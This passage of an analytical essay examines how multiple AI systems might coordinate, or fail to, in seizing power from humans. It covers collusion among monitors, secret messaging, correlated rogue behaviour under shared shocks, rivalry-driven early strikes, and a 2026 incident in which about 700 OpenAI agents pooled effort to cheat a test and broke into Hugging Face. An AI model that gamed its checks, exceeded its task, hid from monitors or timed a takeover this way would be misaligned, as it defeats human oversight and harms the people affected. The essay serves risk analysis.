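The confidence that each AI needs depends on whether the group can succeed without one of its members. Suppose an AI thinks that each of the other three will join with probability q, independently. If the takeover needs all four, the chance that enough of the others join is p = q³, and q has to be about 93% for p to reach 80%. If any three are enough, the AI needs only two of the others, so p = 3q² − 2q³ and q has to be only about 71%. An AI that is 90% sure of each of the others would refuse in the first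 case and join in the second. In the earlier example, the four AIs moved from the first case to the second when the human share fell from 44 to 20. A fall in human power therefore reduces both the number of AIs a plot needs and the confidence each AI needs in the others.

An AI could also report the plot for a reward. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to children who rule a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The children probably lose power once the sociopaths can take the chest. Whether the humans lose power in this way depends on how much the plotters need the informer. If they need every member, one refusal stops them, and the humans can still reward the informer. But if the plotters can win even after the informer warns the humans, it gets no reward and is left with the plotters in power.

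AIs could escape the "nobody moves" equilibrium by making conditional promises, in which each binds itself to join only if enough of the others have bound themselves too. Each would then avoid the risk of acting alone, although humans might still discover the promises. The promises are reliable only to the extent that the AIs can check them, which is one reason it matters so much whether AIs can inspect one another.

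*A common sense case* also sets out an argument from decision theory that superintelligent AIs could coordinate without promises. Good reasoners should converge on similar methods because they are all reasoning about the same reality. Each AI could then predict what the others will decide from its own decision. An AI that thinks this way expects either all of them to join or none, and chooses the outcome it prefers.

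This requires the AIs' reasoning to match very closely at the moment of decision. AIs that share the same logic could still differ in what they stand to lose, how likely they think success is, and whether they believe the others reason this way. An AI that thinks its choice has no bearing on what the others do still faces the original game, with both equilibria. The post treats the argument as plausible but doesn't rely on it.

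### Weaker systems acting together

Coordination would also let AIs take over while each of them is less capable. Clarke and Martin, who compared seven published scenarios of AI takeover, make this point about one by Paul Christiano, in which AI systems throughout society come to seek influence that nobody meant them to have. They think humans would probably have less time to regain control if the AIs happened to learn similar goals or were good at cooperating, because the AIs could then pool their resources and take control "at a lower level of individual capability".

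Coordination could greatly reduce the strength each AI needs to win. If humans have a strength of 44, a lone AI needs more than 44. If the AIs' strengths add up, four equal AIs need more than 11 each, and ten need more than 4.4 each. If they lose half their combined strength by getting in one another's way, these figures double to 22 and 8.8, still far below 44.

Besides winning a fight, the AIs have to recruit partners and keep the group secret, which is harder with ten members than with four. Weaker AIs are also likely to be worse at hiding messages and at judging whether a partner will keep its word. Cooperation therefore lowers the capability each AI needs in a fight, but not necessarily the capability it needs to organise one. Similar goals would make organising easier, since the AIs would have less to bargain over.

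Testing AI systems one at a time could miss a joint capability. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individuals to groups, because a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Anderson also says that the safety documents developers publish for new models contain hardly any tests of groups.

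### Systems from different makers

B, C and D could be copies of A or systems from rival companies. If they are copies that want the same future for the world as A, all four count as one agent by Carlsmith's criterion, and B, C and D don't restrain A.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a "lineage" of AI instances whose growth rate depends on how the instances behave. Alignment with humans slows the lineage's growth in normal times but helps it through shocks. If the instances choose separately, the lineage can hedge by containing some that are aligned and some that serve themselves. If all instances must do the same thing in each generation, the lineage can't hedge in this way. Its long-run growth rate is then a weighted average of the rates for the two behaviours, so it grows fastest by always using whichever has the higher rate. Full alignment is the best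 choice under a narrower range of conditions than when instances choose separately. Copies that act as a unit would therefore leave humans without dissenting copies to rely on, and in this model they would also be harder to keep aligned.

AIs from different companies have different training and may have different goals, so there is more reason to hope that one of them would refuse, though how much more is disputed. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes two extremes. Some people expect a variety of AIs to provide checks and balances like those in the US constitution, while Yudkowsky worried that AIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to function as one. The post takes a position between the two, without saying which is closer to the truth. It adds that both could be right, because the AIs might keep one another in check and still rule humans as a government that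 nobody can check.

In the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs set to watch one another would likely collude once they were smart enough to matter. They add that AI models can already send one another secret messages, even after separate training. They also see a dilemma in choosing the monitors, which must be clever enough to see through the AIs they watch but not so clever that they might betray humans themselves. The dilemma is milder if the monitors are specialists, because a system could be excellent at spotting one kind of deception and have no ability to plan a coup.

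AIs wouldn't have to be on good terms to cooperate. *A common sense case* compares them to two colonial powers that hate each other. A local tribe tries to play one off against the other, but the powers talk to each other much more often than either talks to the tribe. Each learns what the tribe has offered, they make better offers to each other, and the tribe loses out. But the Iroquois did manage to play France and Britain off against each other for decades, because both powers wanted their support. To do the same, humans would need to keep something that the AIs couldn't easily get without them.

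*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) questions whether capable AIs will cooperate by default. It argues that competition favours cooperation only under specific conditions, and that companies do not deploy AI under those conditions. Several AIs might collude, but they might also undercut one another or reach a deadlock. The paper presents poor cooperation as a reason to worry about AI, but it also gives humans some protection, because AIs that are bad at cooperating with people could be just as bad at working together against them.

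How well AI systems coordinate may depend largely on what developers train them to do. Developers now train AI agents to work in teams on tasks too large for one agent. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like*, a post from 2026, argues that this also enables agents to cooperate in ways people don't want, because the situations are so similar. One reader replied that collusion is a secret agreement, and that developers could probably train models not to make such agreements if they accepted some loss of usefulness. That would help against hidden plots, but agents can also do damage together without hiding it.

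The post distinguishes the ability to collude from the tendency to collude, and training could affect the two differently. Anderson thinks that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent may make them more willing to drop their own task for the group's. Training them to compete may instead lead to conflict and attempts to gain power over other agents. If rival companies all train their systems for teamwork, the systems could develop similar habits without sharing any code.

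Anderson still recommends choosing monitors from a different model family than the AI they watch, since instances of one model are likely to go wrong in the same circumstances. Commercial secrecy is another reason to do so. Companies hide the inner workings of their best models from competitors, so an AI from one company would have trouble inspecting an AI from another. Secrecy wouldn't protect against collusion between open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can download.

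## What has been observed of AI systems acting together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning for their outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

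### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since no OpenAI model has solved 198 of the 898. An agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a software service that all the agents used, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

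The agents wanted to cheat on the test, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained answers. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. All the agents shared the mistaken belief behind this joint effort, and none of them corrected it.

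Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. None of the listed motives was power over people, but 66 of the agents had a broader interest in getting shared infrastructure or login details, which would be useful for almost any goal. An AI model sorted these motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

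No agent was in charge at the start, but leaders soon emerged. One agent that joined later had the same task as the founder of the message board and a much larger budget for it. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. It played only a small part in directing the attack on Hugging Face. One of the main coordinators in the attack was the first agent to run its own commands on the company's servers.

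The agents also invented rules for working together. They named owners for shared files, announced holds on risky changes and let others veto a plan. When one file's owner stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody answered. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These methods are crude compared with reading one another's minds, but they were enough for several days of joint work.

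Some agents took risks for the group. Certain experiments could ruin the volunteer's own task, and the main coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. One recruit asked for a two-hour delay, came under pressure to keep its promise and apparently went through with the experiment. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out of its own attempt because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. The agents did not seem to act as a single agent with one goal, or purely in their own interest.

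### Hardly anyone refused

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part. Participation was about 20% until an agent confirmed that a way into Hugging Face worked, and then it rose quickly. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused to take part at all. They found three to six agents that considered alerting humans, but none that alerted them.

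This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that some AI systems will refuse to join a plot or report it. But these agents had no obvious way to reach a human and no reward for doing so, and some thought that reporting wasn't their job. A developer could change all of that. Ethical objections sometimes changed what agents did. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first agent obeyed.

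The agents' willingness to cooperate came partly from their training. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards switched off for the test. Agents had already used improvised channels to share information during training, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over one training run. The incident is therefore consistent with the worry that training AI systems to work together also prepares them to do so in ways nobody wants. We cannot learn from it whether copies cooperate more readily than unrelated systems, because both models came from the same company.

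The investigation has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse them. They caught the model making errors and cannot rule out that it misled them. The incident also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI, the developer, says the safeguards and instructions it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test, but this figure is preliminary.

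### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and *conflict* is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as between sellers who should be competing.

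The Hugging Face incident was closest to collusion because the agents worked together when OpenAI wanted each to work alone, although they weren't competitors. Agents also miscoordinated, for example when they ignored a hold and overwrote one another's files. The pressure on reluctant volunteers was closer to conflict, since an agent's interest in its own task differed from the group's interest in an experiment.

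Miscoordination and conflict between AI systems could protect humans from a joint takeover, but they could also cause serious harm without any plot, for instance if AI systems that ran an electricity grid failed to agree on who should supply what. Making AI systems better at cooperating reduces the risk of such failures but may increase the risk of a joint takeover.

### Experiments with prices

Collusion is relatively easy to measure in a market, because economists can calculate what rival sellers would charge if each chose its best price given the others' prices. Sellers that keep charging more than that may be colluding, even if they have never communicated. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes research on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which pricing programs reach such high prices without being designed to collude. Calvano and colleagues showed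 in 2020 that even simple programs that learn by trial and error can reach them.

Language models can also keep prices above the competitive level. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in markets with two or three sellers, and at least one of the models did so in both kinds of market. The main weakness for present purposes is that the groups were small. Each seller had at most two rivals to watch, far fewer than it would have among hundreds of agents.

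In a textbook model of collusion, a high price is harder to sustain when there are more sellers. Suppose n sellers charge a high price and split a profit of π equally in each period. A seller that slightly undercuts the rest takes all of π once, and then a price war leaves every seller with no profit. Let δ be the value a seller places on a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now. Keeping to the high price is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth π, so a seller has no reason to undercut if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That minimum is 0.5 with two sellers, about 0.67 with three and 0.9 with ten.

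In this model, one impatient seller can ruin the arrangement unless the others give it a bigger share. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which studies whether collusion between language models survives the differences found in real markets, similarly concludes from its own model that collusion is harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others. These results give some reason to prefer a varied population of AI systems, at least where each system could gain by defecting.

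There is also evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose in places with two competing firms after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. The firms chose whether to adopt it, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The same review notes that most research on pricing algorithms covers only two sellers, and that both theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder in larger groups.

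The 700 agents at OpenAI probably managed to cooperate because they had little to fight over. An agent that cheated on its own task took nothing from the others, whereas a seller that undercuts its rivals takes their customers. An agent also lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery, and one that stayed out did the group little harm unless it alerted someone. AI systems planning a takeover would all gain from weakening humans, but they would also be rivals for whatever they won.

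Pricing experiments are also a poor guide to takeovers because the sellers in them interact repeatedly. Each seller can later punish a rival for undercutting it, and that threat keeps prices high. A takeover might be attempted only once, with no later round in which to punish a system that broke ranks.

### Would tests of single models find a dangerous group?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task humans routinely do) may first appear as a group of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself. The agents would have different skills and tools, and would pass each task to whichever agent could do it best. To write a financial report, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth coordinate the work and write the summary.

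"Distributional AGI Safety", a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, argues that general intelligence could first emerge from a group of specialised AI agents, mainly because of cost. A top model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have reason to link cheaper specialists together. The group's abilities might then grow slowly as specialists joined, or jump when somebody introduced a better program for dividing up the work. People might also fill some gaps, for instance by doing physical tasks that the agents assigned to them. The paper calls this "patchwork AGI" and warns that people may not recognise it when it arrives.

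The idea is still a hypothesis, and cost could also favour a single general model if such models became cheap enough. The Hugging Face incident supports only part of it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent would probably not have reached, even over a very long run. But most of the agents were copies of one model, so the group seems to have benefited more from numbers and shared discoveries than from a mix of specialists. Nobody has compared the group with an equal number of truly isolated agents, so we don't know how much the message board added.

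Sharing discoveries could have added a great deal to what the agents could do. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and any one agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working out each step. A single agent has a one in a billion chance of completing all three. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 800,000. But if they share each step as soon as one of them finds it, the group has a 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, chance of finding a given step and about a 34% chance of completing all three. This overstates what copies of one model could do, because they tend to get stuck in the same places. Even so, an attack that would almost never show up in tests of one agent could be fairly likely for a group.

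*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) argues that someone who runs a group of agents could greatly change what the group can do just by improving how messages travel between them, without changing the results of tests on each agent. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, agree with Anderson that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and add that even someone who could read every message might fail to notice the agents coordinating.

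There are too many possible groups of AI agents to test them all. Twenty different agents can form more than a million combinations, and the agents may belong to companies that won't share them. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring groups in use instead. They would track the hardest tasks that groups can solve but their members can't solve alone, how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

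Tests and records of single models can still give useful warnings. They can show whether a model is good at hacking, cheats when a task is impossible or uses a channel it shouldn't. OpenAI had signs of this kind before July. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team had seen some of this activity. On 27 June, staff following up a security alert linked it to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The later attack may have been hard to predict from any one agent, but staff had already seen agents communicating without permission.

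### How far the agents were from a strategic advantage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's computer systems. That is a serious break-in, but a major strategic advantage (MSA) would require the ability to cause something like ten million deaths, and neither account gives evidence that the agents had it. They had no weapons, and they ran on OpenAI's computers.

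The agents also had a task that was unusually easy to agree on. Thousands of them faced the same test, many were stuck for the same reason, and a solution for one could help the rest. They made many attempts to get past automated security checks but rarely wrote about hiding from people. AI systems that wanted to disempower humans would have to keep a much more dangerous plan secret and keep cooperating when humans fought back.

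Having the same developer made the agents better able to cooperate but also easier to stop. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, though they don't know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Later that month, OpenAI disabled the message boards, rebuilt the affected systems and stopped all training and use of the research model. If the agents had come from ten companies in several countries, no single company could have taken all these steps.

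OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, when it was following up an alert about different activity. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model had found code and key material that the earlier agents left behind when they were shut down, and had used it to regain administrator access to the shared software service.

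## Advantage without coordination

AI systems could also take power from humans without working together. In Carlsmith's example, agent A escapes from an AI company, copies itself onto server farms in one country and starts gathering power. Later, agent B does much the same in another country. The two never communicate, and B may not know that A has escaped. Humans could end up with no power at all if such escapes happen often enough and they can't notice, contain and correct each one, even if the agents are fighting one another the whole time.

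A set of AI agents has a correlation decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if they could gain control of the world by all seeking power in the same period, even without coordinating. Cutting off communication between the agents might stop a plot, but it wouldn't remove this danger, because they don't need to agree on anything.

### How long humans have to respond

Whether AI systems A and B are dangerous together depends largely on how quickly humans deal with A. If B escapes six months after A, people may already have deleted A's copies and recovered full control. If B escapes after a few days, they have to fight both at once. This is why Carlsmith separates short-term from long-term correlation DSAs. He doesn't say how many days count as short, and a fixed number would make little sense, because a month is enough time for a government that can contain an escaped agent in a day but not for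 one that needs a year.

Agents that could disempower humans with a year between the first escape and the last could presumably also do it if they all escaped within a week. The reverse often isn't true, since humans might defeat the same agents one by one over a year. Long-term correlation DSAs should therefore be rarer, but they are more worrying when they exist, because the escapes don't have to happen close together. At the other extreme, some sets of agents would win only if every member acted at the same moment. These sets meet the definition, but their members would almost certainly never all act at once without coordination.

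Humans can reduce the danger by responding faster, even if the agents don't change. But advanced AI may slow the human response. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world with a great many AI systems that think very quickly and have seen far more data about their fields than any person has. People who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but AI may take over that work too, which would make it harder for humans to notice that something had gone wrong. OpenAI was already slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

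### Why separate agents might act at the same time

In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) says that anyone who predicts an uncoordinated takeover must explain why all the agents involved, rather than only one, are misaligned (have goals that conflict with what people want). They must also explain why all these agents act within the relevant period.

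A war, a natural disaster or another breakdown of order could explain why several AI systems seek power at the same time. Carlsmith treats an agent's decision to "go rogue", or seek power that nobody meant it to have, as a choice between its best rogue option and its best obedient one. The agent weighs how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad failure would be, how likely success is, and how content it is to obey. A war could make success more likely for every agent, because the people who would normally stop them are busy. Suppose one agent needs a 60% chance of success before it will try and another needs 80%. If a war raises the chance from 50% to 85% for both, both will try without having communicated.

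This applies to agents with very different goals only if nearly all of them have a use for power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) spells out this assumption as the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning that rational agents with most possible final goals tend by default to seek it. But other considerations can outweigh this tendency. An agent that strongly objects to lying, or is happy with its present work, might stay out of the war even if power would be useful to it. Carlsmith thinks some of his earlier work was too vague on this point, and that people too often move from "power would be useful" to "the agent will go after it".

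An agent that moves first could also prompt others to attack. The disorder it causes may make their attacks easier, or they may want a share of what it wins. They may also strike early because they fear that humans will catch the first agent and then tighten controls on all AI systems. If they join in to help the first mover, the takeover becomes partly coordinated, even if the agents never communicated beforehand. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack likewise joined only after one of them had confirmed a way in, though they shared a message board and weren't seeking power over people.

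Similar training could explain why many agents are misaligned in the first place. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) and its comments, Evan Hubinger expects that aligned and misaligned AI systems will not exist side by side, partly because organisations will copy one another's methods even when those methods have known safety problems. A commenter objected that systems might share algorithms but receive different further training for different jobs, which would significantly affect their alignment. Hubinger replied that such training matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough to do all the jobs, he thinks, further training mostly determines which job the system does and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do it.

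The commenter also asked why misaligned systems should all learn the same wrong goal. This question matters for Hubinger's own scenario, in which the systems coordinate to defect together. It matters much less for a correlation DSA, because agents with quite different wrong goals could each decide that power would help them achieve those goals.

A second company's AI adds more safety the more its training differs from the first company's. Carlsmith describes a case where company A's best model goes rogue and people ask company B's best model to help stop it, but B's model then goes rogue for its own reasons. He thinks this is less likely if B uses notably different training techniques. Copies of one model are highly correlated in their alignment, but he also expects some correlation between generations of models and between models from companies that use similar methods. Developers often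 combine several safety techniques so that one still works when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this helps only to the extent that the techniques don't fail under the same conditions.

In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten such systems is aligned is about 65%. If either all the systems inherit the same flaws or none do, the probability stays at 10%, no matter how many systems people build.

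### An illustration with ten agents

The numbers here are invented. Ten agents each have a 10% chance of seeking power in a given month. Humans can deal with up to five at once, but six or more overwhelm them. If the agents act independently and humans correct every case within the month, the number of agents seeking power, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10, which is about 0.015%.

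Slower correction makes this much worse, even though the agents are still independent. If an agent stays at large for m months after seeking power, its chance of being at large at any given moment is 1 − 0.9ᵐ.

| Time humans need to correct each case | Chance that a given agent is at large | Chance that six or more are at large at once |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 10% | 0.015% |
| Three months | 27% | 2.9% |
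| Six months | 47% | 30% |

Suppose humans again need only a month, but a shock hits all ten agents in 10% of months. During a shock, each agent's chance of seeking power is 70%. In other months it is about 3.3%, which keeps the average at 10%. Six or more agents seek power in about 85% of the months with a shock and almost never in the others. The overall chance that six or more seek power is therefore about 8.5% a month, nearly 600 times as high as for independent agents.

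Tests that measured each agent's average behaviour would find the same 10% rate in both cases. The agents that respond to a shared shock would also give humans less warning. At least one of ten agents would seek power in about 65% of months if they were independent, compared with 36% if they shared the shock. People might take the fewer months with power-seeking as a sign of safety.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the 70% figure. If a shock raised each agent's chance only to 40%, and the average were still 10%, the joint chance would be about 1.7%, still more than a hundred times the figure for independent agents. Nobody knows what the real numbers would be, or whether a shock would make most AI systems more likely to seek power.

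### Christiano's cascade of failures

The fullest scenario of this kind is the second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. Christiano argues that a system that wants influence for its own purposes would score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. They are more likely because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes systems gradually, and they might learn to do roughly what people want before they are sophisticated enough to fake it. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

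Influence-seeking would be hard to remove once it arose. If people give more influence to systems that seem honest and helpful, a system that seeks influence does best by seeming that way. People could build other AI systems to catch the influence-seekers, but those systems would come from the same kind of training and might seek influence too.

For a while, the influence-seeking systems mostly make themselves useful. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when people try to shut it down. Most people understand there is a danger but can't tell how large it is, and fixing it would be expensive. They may wait for a clear warning before they act, but if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them.

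Eventually, society depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if a large number failed together. Before that point, people would probably have shut down any influence-seekers that misbehaved. Now the influence-seekers have more to gain from holding influence after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate with existing institutions.

Christiano expects the collapse to start during a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few automated systems fail in response, which makes the disruption worse. More systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training and start failing too. Frightened people also make mistakes as the usual incentives break down. This resembles an ordinary accident in a complicated system, such as a power cut that spreads from one region to the next, except that humans are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they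 probably can't get rid of.

The same thing could happen without any obvious destruction. Military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces don't carry it out. Their response might depend on other systems that also failed to follow their orders.

In Christiano's scenario, malfunctions create an opening and influence-seeking systems use it. These two kinds of failure call for different remedies. A system that malfunctions because conditions are unfamiliar isn't seeking power, so a chain of malfunctions alone wouldn't show that anyone had a correlation DSA. Better testing and manual backups would help against malfunctions, but a system that stops cooperating when it sees its chance might pass every test until then.

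The scenario also requires many systems to recognise, at about the same time, that humans can no longer recover. A system that thought so too early would act alone and probably fail, which would warn humans. Commenters on Hubinger's post made similar arguments. One suggested that AI systems might become good at deception, and at judging their own chances, before they were able to take over. They would then wait until they were ready, so their first attempt would probably succeed. Another replied that AI systems would have reasons to deceive people over smaller things long before that, for instance by tricking a chief executive into handing over a company's money.

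The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the second view, because it was a serious and visible failure by agents that were far from able to take over. It doesn't settle the matter, because careless agents can reveal themselves early while more patient ones stay hidden, and humans may respond to the careless ones without learning anything about the rest.

### Whether this is really an advantage

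"Strategic advantage" is an odd name for what the ten agents in the illustration have, because none of them can decide that humans will lose power. Each controls only its own choice and may know nothing about the other nine. They might not even benefit, since some could be destroyed in the collapse they help cause.

The word "advantage" can also mislead people about what to do, because they will probably look for a leader, a plan or secret messages when a group is said to have one, and there may be none. Humans could still protect themselves by correcting failures faster, training systems in more varied ways and keeping essential services running without AI.

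The term is still worth keeping. A single AI with a DSA is alarming because humans are safe only as long as it doesn't choose to take over. A set of agents with a correlation DSA is alarming for the same reason, except that safety depends on many separate choices. If researchers counted only groups that could coordinate, they might call a world safe because its AI systems couldn't communicate, even though humans would lose everything if those systems went rogue in the same month.

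Carlsmith has since introduced a broader term, *global vulnerability condition*. Humanity is in this condition if it keeps its power only because AI systems don't choose to seek it, because people actively and successfully restrict those systems, or through some mix of the two. A single AI with a DSA is an extreme case. He separates cases where people still hope to block every dangerous option from cases where some AI systems already have such options and people rely at least partly on those systems' motives. The term keeps what was useful about "advantage" without implying that anyone is in a position to use it.

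The new term, "vulnerability", is looser in that it requires only a non-trivial chance that failures would lead to a full loss of control, whereas agents with a correlation DSA *would* disempower nearly all humans if they all sought power. Many more situations therefore count as vulnerabilities. Being vulnerable also doesn't mean that disaster is likely, because the AI systems might not want to go rogue. Even so, "vulnerability" seems the better word for uncoordinated cases, and "correlation DSA" can still name the stricter condition.

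An agent that knows the others will follow it is an exception. It could start a collapse on purpose, even though it couldn't control what came next. If the collapse were deadly enough, the agent would have a major strategic advantage (MSA) of its own.

### Catastrophe is easier than lasting control

Uncoordinated agents are more likely to reach a major strategic advantage than a decisive one if their actions are only weakly correlated. Suppose three of the ten agents could cause a global catastrophe by seeking power in the same month, but disempowering humanity would still take six.

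| Agents seeking power in the same month | Independent agents | Agents that respond to a shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more (catastrophe) | 7% | 10% |
| Six or more (disempowerment) | 0.015% | 8.5% |

For independent agents, catastrophe is hundreds of times more likely than disempowerment. With a shared shock, the two are almost equally likely, because an event that sets off the three agents needed for catastrophe will usually set off the six needed for disempowerment. In this example, correlation therefore greatly increases the chance of disempowerment while barely changing the chance of catastrophe.

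Destruction also requires less cooperation than control does. If one agent disables a country's power grid and another attacks its water supply, each makes the other's damage worse, even if the two are enemies. But to keep humans out of power, the agents have to hold on to what they took, and they may lose it to one another or to people who still control the data centres. A catastrophe can also be over before humans have time to respond.

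The agents could gain a decisive strategic advantage if people can't switch them off, either because copies survive elsewhere or because hospitals, food supplies and armies would stop working without them. They could also gain it if three of the ten agents cause a catastrophe and the turbulence that Sotala describes prompts the other seven to act.

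## Why rivalry can bring an early strike

An AI system that expects to grow strong enough to take over the world has a reason to behave well in the meantime. If it strikes with a 30% chance of success when waiting a year would have raised that to 99%, it gives up most of its chance of taking over. Fear of rivals can remove this reason to wait.

### Two AIs that fear each other

Sotala imagines two AIs, each able to gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it prepares for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first and get ahead. Each therefore does best to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. An AI with a 5% chance today would act now if it expected only a 2% chance next year.

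Sotala suggests that the first AI to turn on its makers might do so only to gain more freedom to act and a position from which to defeat takeover attempts by stronger AIs. This probably requires less capability than taking over the world, so AIs might start breaking away from human control well before any of them could do that.

Sotala's scenario "The wars of the desperate AIs" extends this reasoning from two AIs to many. In it, many weak prototypes attack humanity despite poor odds. These AIs would need an unusual mix of traits. They must be strategic enough to weigh their prospects against those of rivals they may never have met, yet too weak to win, and they must want something they can't get by obeying.

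### Growing stronger while rivals multiply

One informal model, from an online discussion of AI risk, expresses Sotala's dilemma in terms of two growth rates. The AIs in the model are single-minded maximisers with incompatible goals, so only one can get what it wants. An AI's chance of defeating humanity, P, starts at 1% and grows exponentially until it reaches 100%. The number of AIs, N, also grows exponentially. Once humans are gone, the AIs fight one another, each with an equal chance of winning, so an AI's overall chance of success is P/N.

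Suppose P doubles every year while N starts at one and grows by 50% a year. The AI should wait about six and a half years, until it is sure to beat humanity. By then there are about 15 AIs, so its overall chance is about 7%. It should then strike at once, since more waiting only adds rivals. A faster plan could be better even if it were riskier. If the AI had a 50% chance of beating humanity after three years, its overall chance would be about 15%.

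If N instead triples every year, the AI's overall chance falls from the first day, so it does best to attack immediately, with a 1% chance of success. An AI that started at 10% or 0.001% with the same growth rates would also attack at once, because the starting odds don't affect the timing. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early.

An AI's rivals can include newer versions of itself. If an update changes a model's goal, the old model gets nothing when the new one wins, and the new one will usually be more capable. A test version that its developers are certain to replace has the least time to act. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs capable of improving themselves will probably fear more capable systems, including improved versions of themselves, and will therefore avoid self-improvement. Salib allows that some AIs might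 not recognise the risk and that others might solve the alignment problem and improve safely. But an AI that holds back improves its own chances more slowly, and it still faces replacement because it can't stop its developer from building a successor.

The model's creator expects the number of rival AIs to grow faster than any one AI's chance of taking over, because taking over the world is hard and early AGIs will be flawed. On this view, an AI is unlikely to build up power for years while life goes on as usual. People would instead see failed attacks, sabotage between AIs, and AIs informing on one another.

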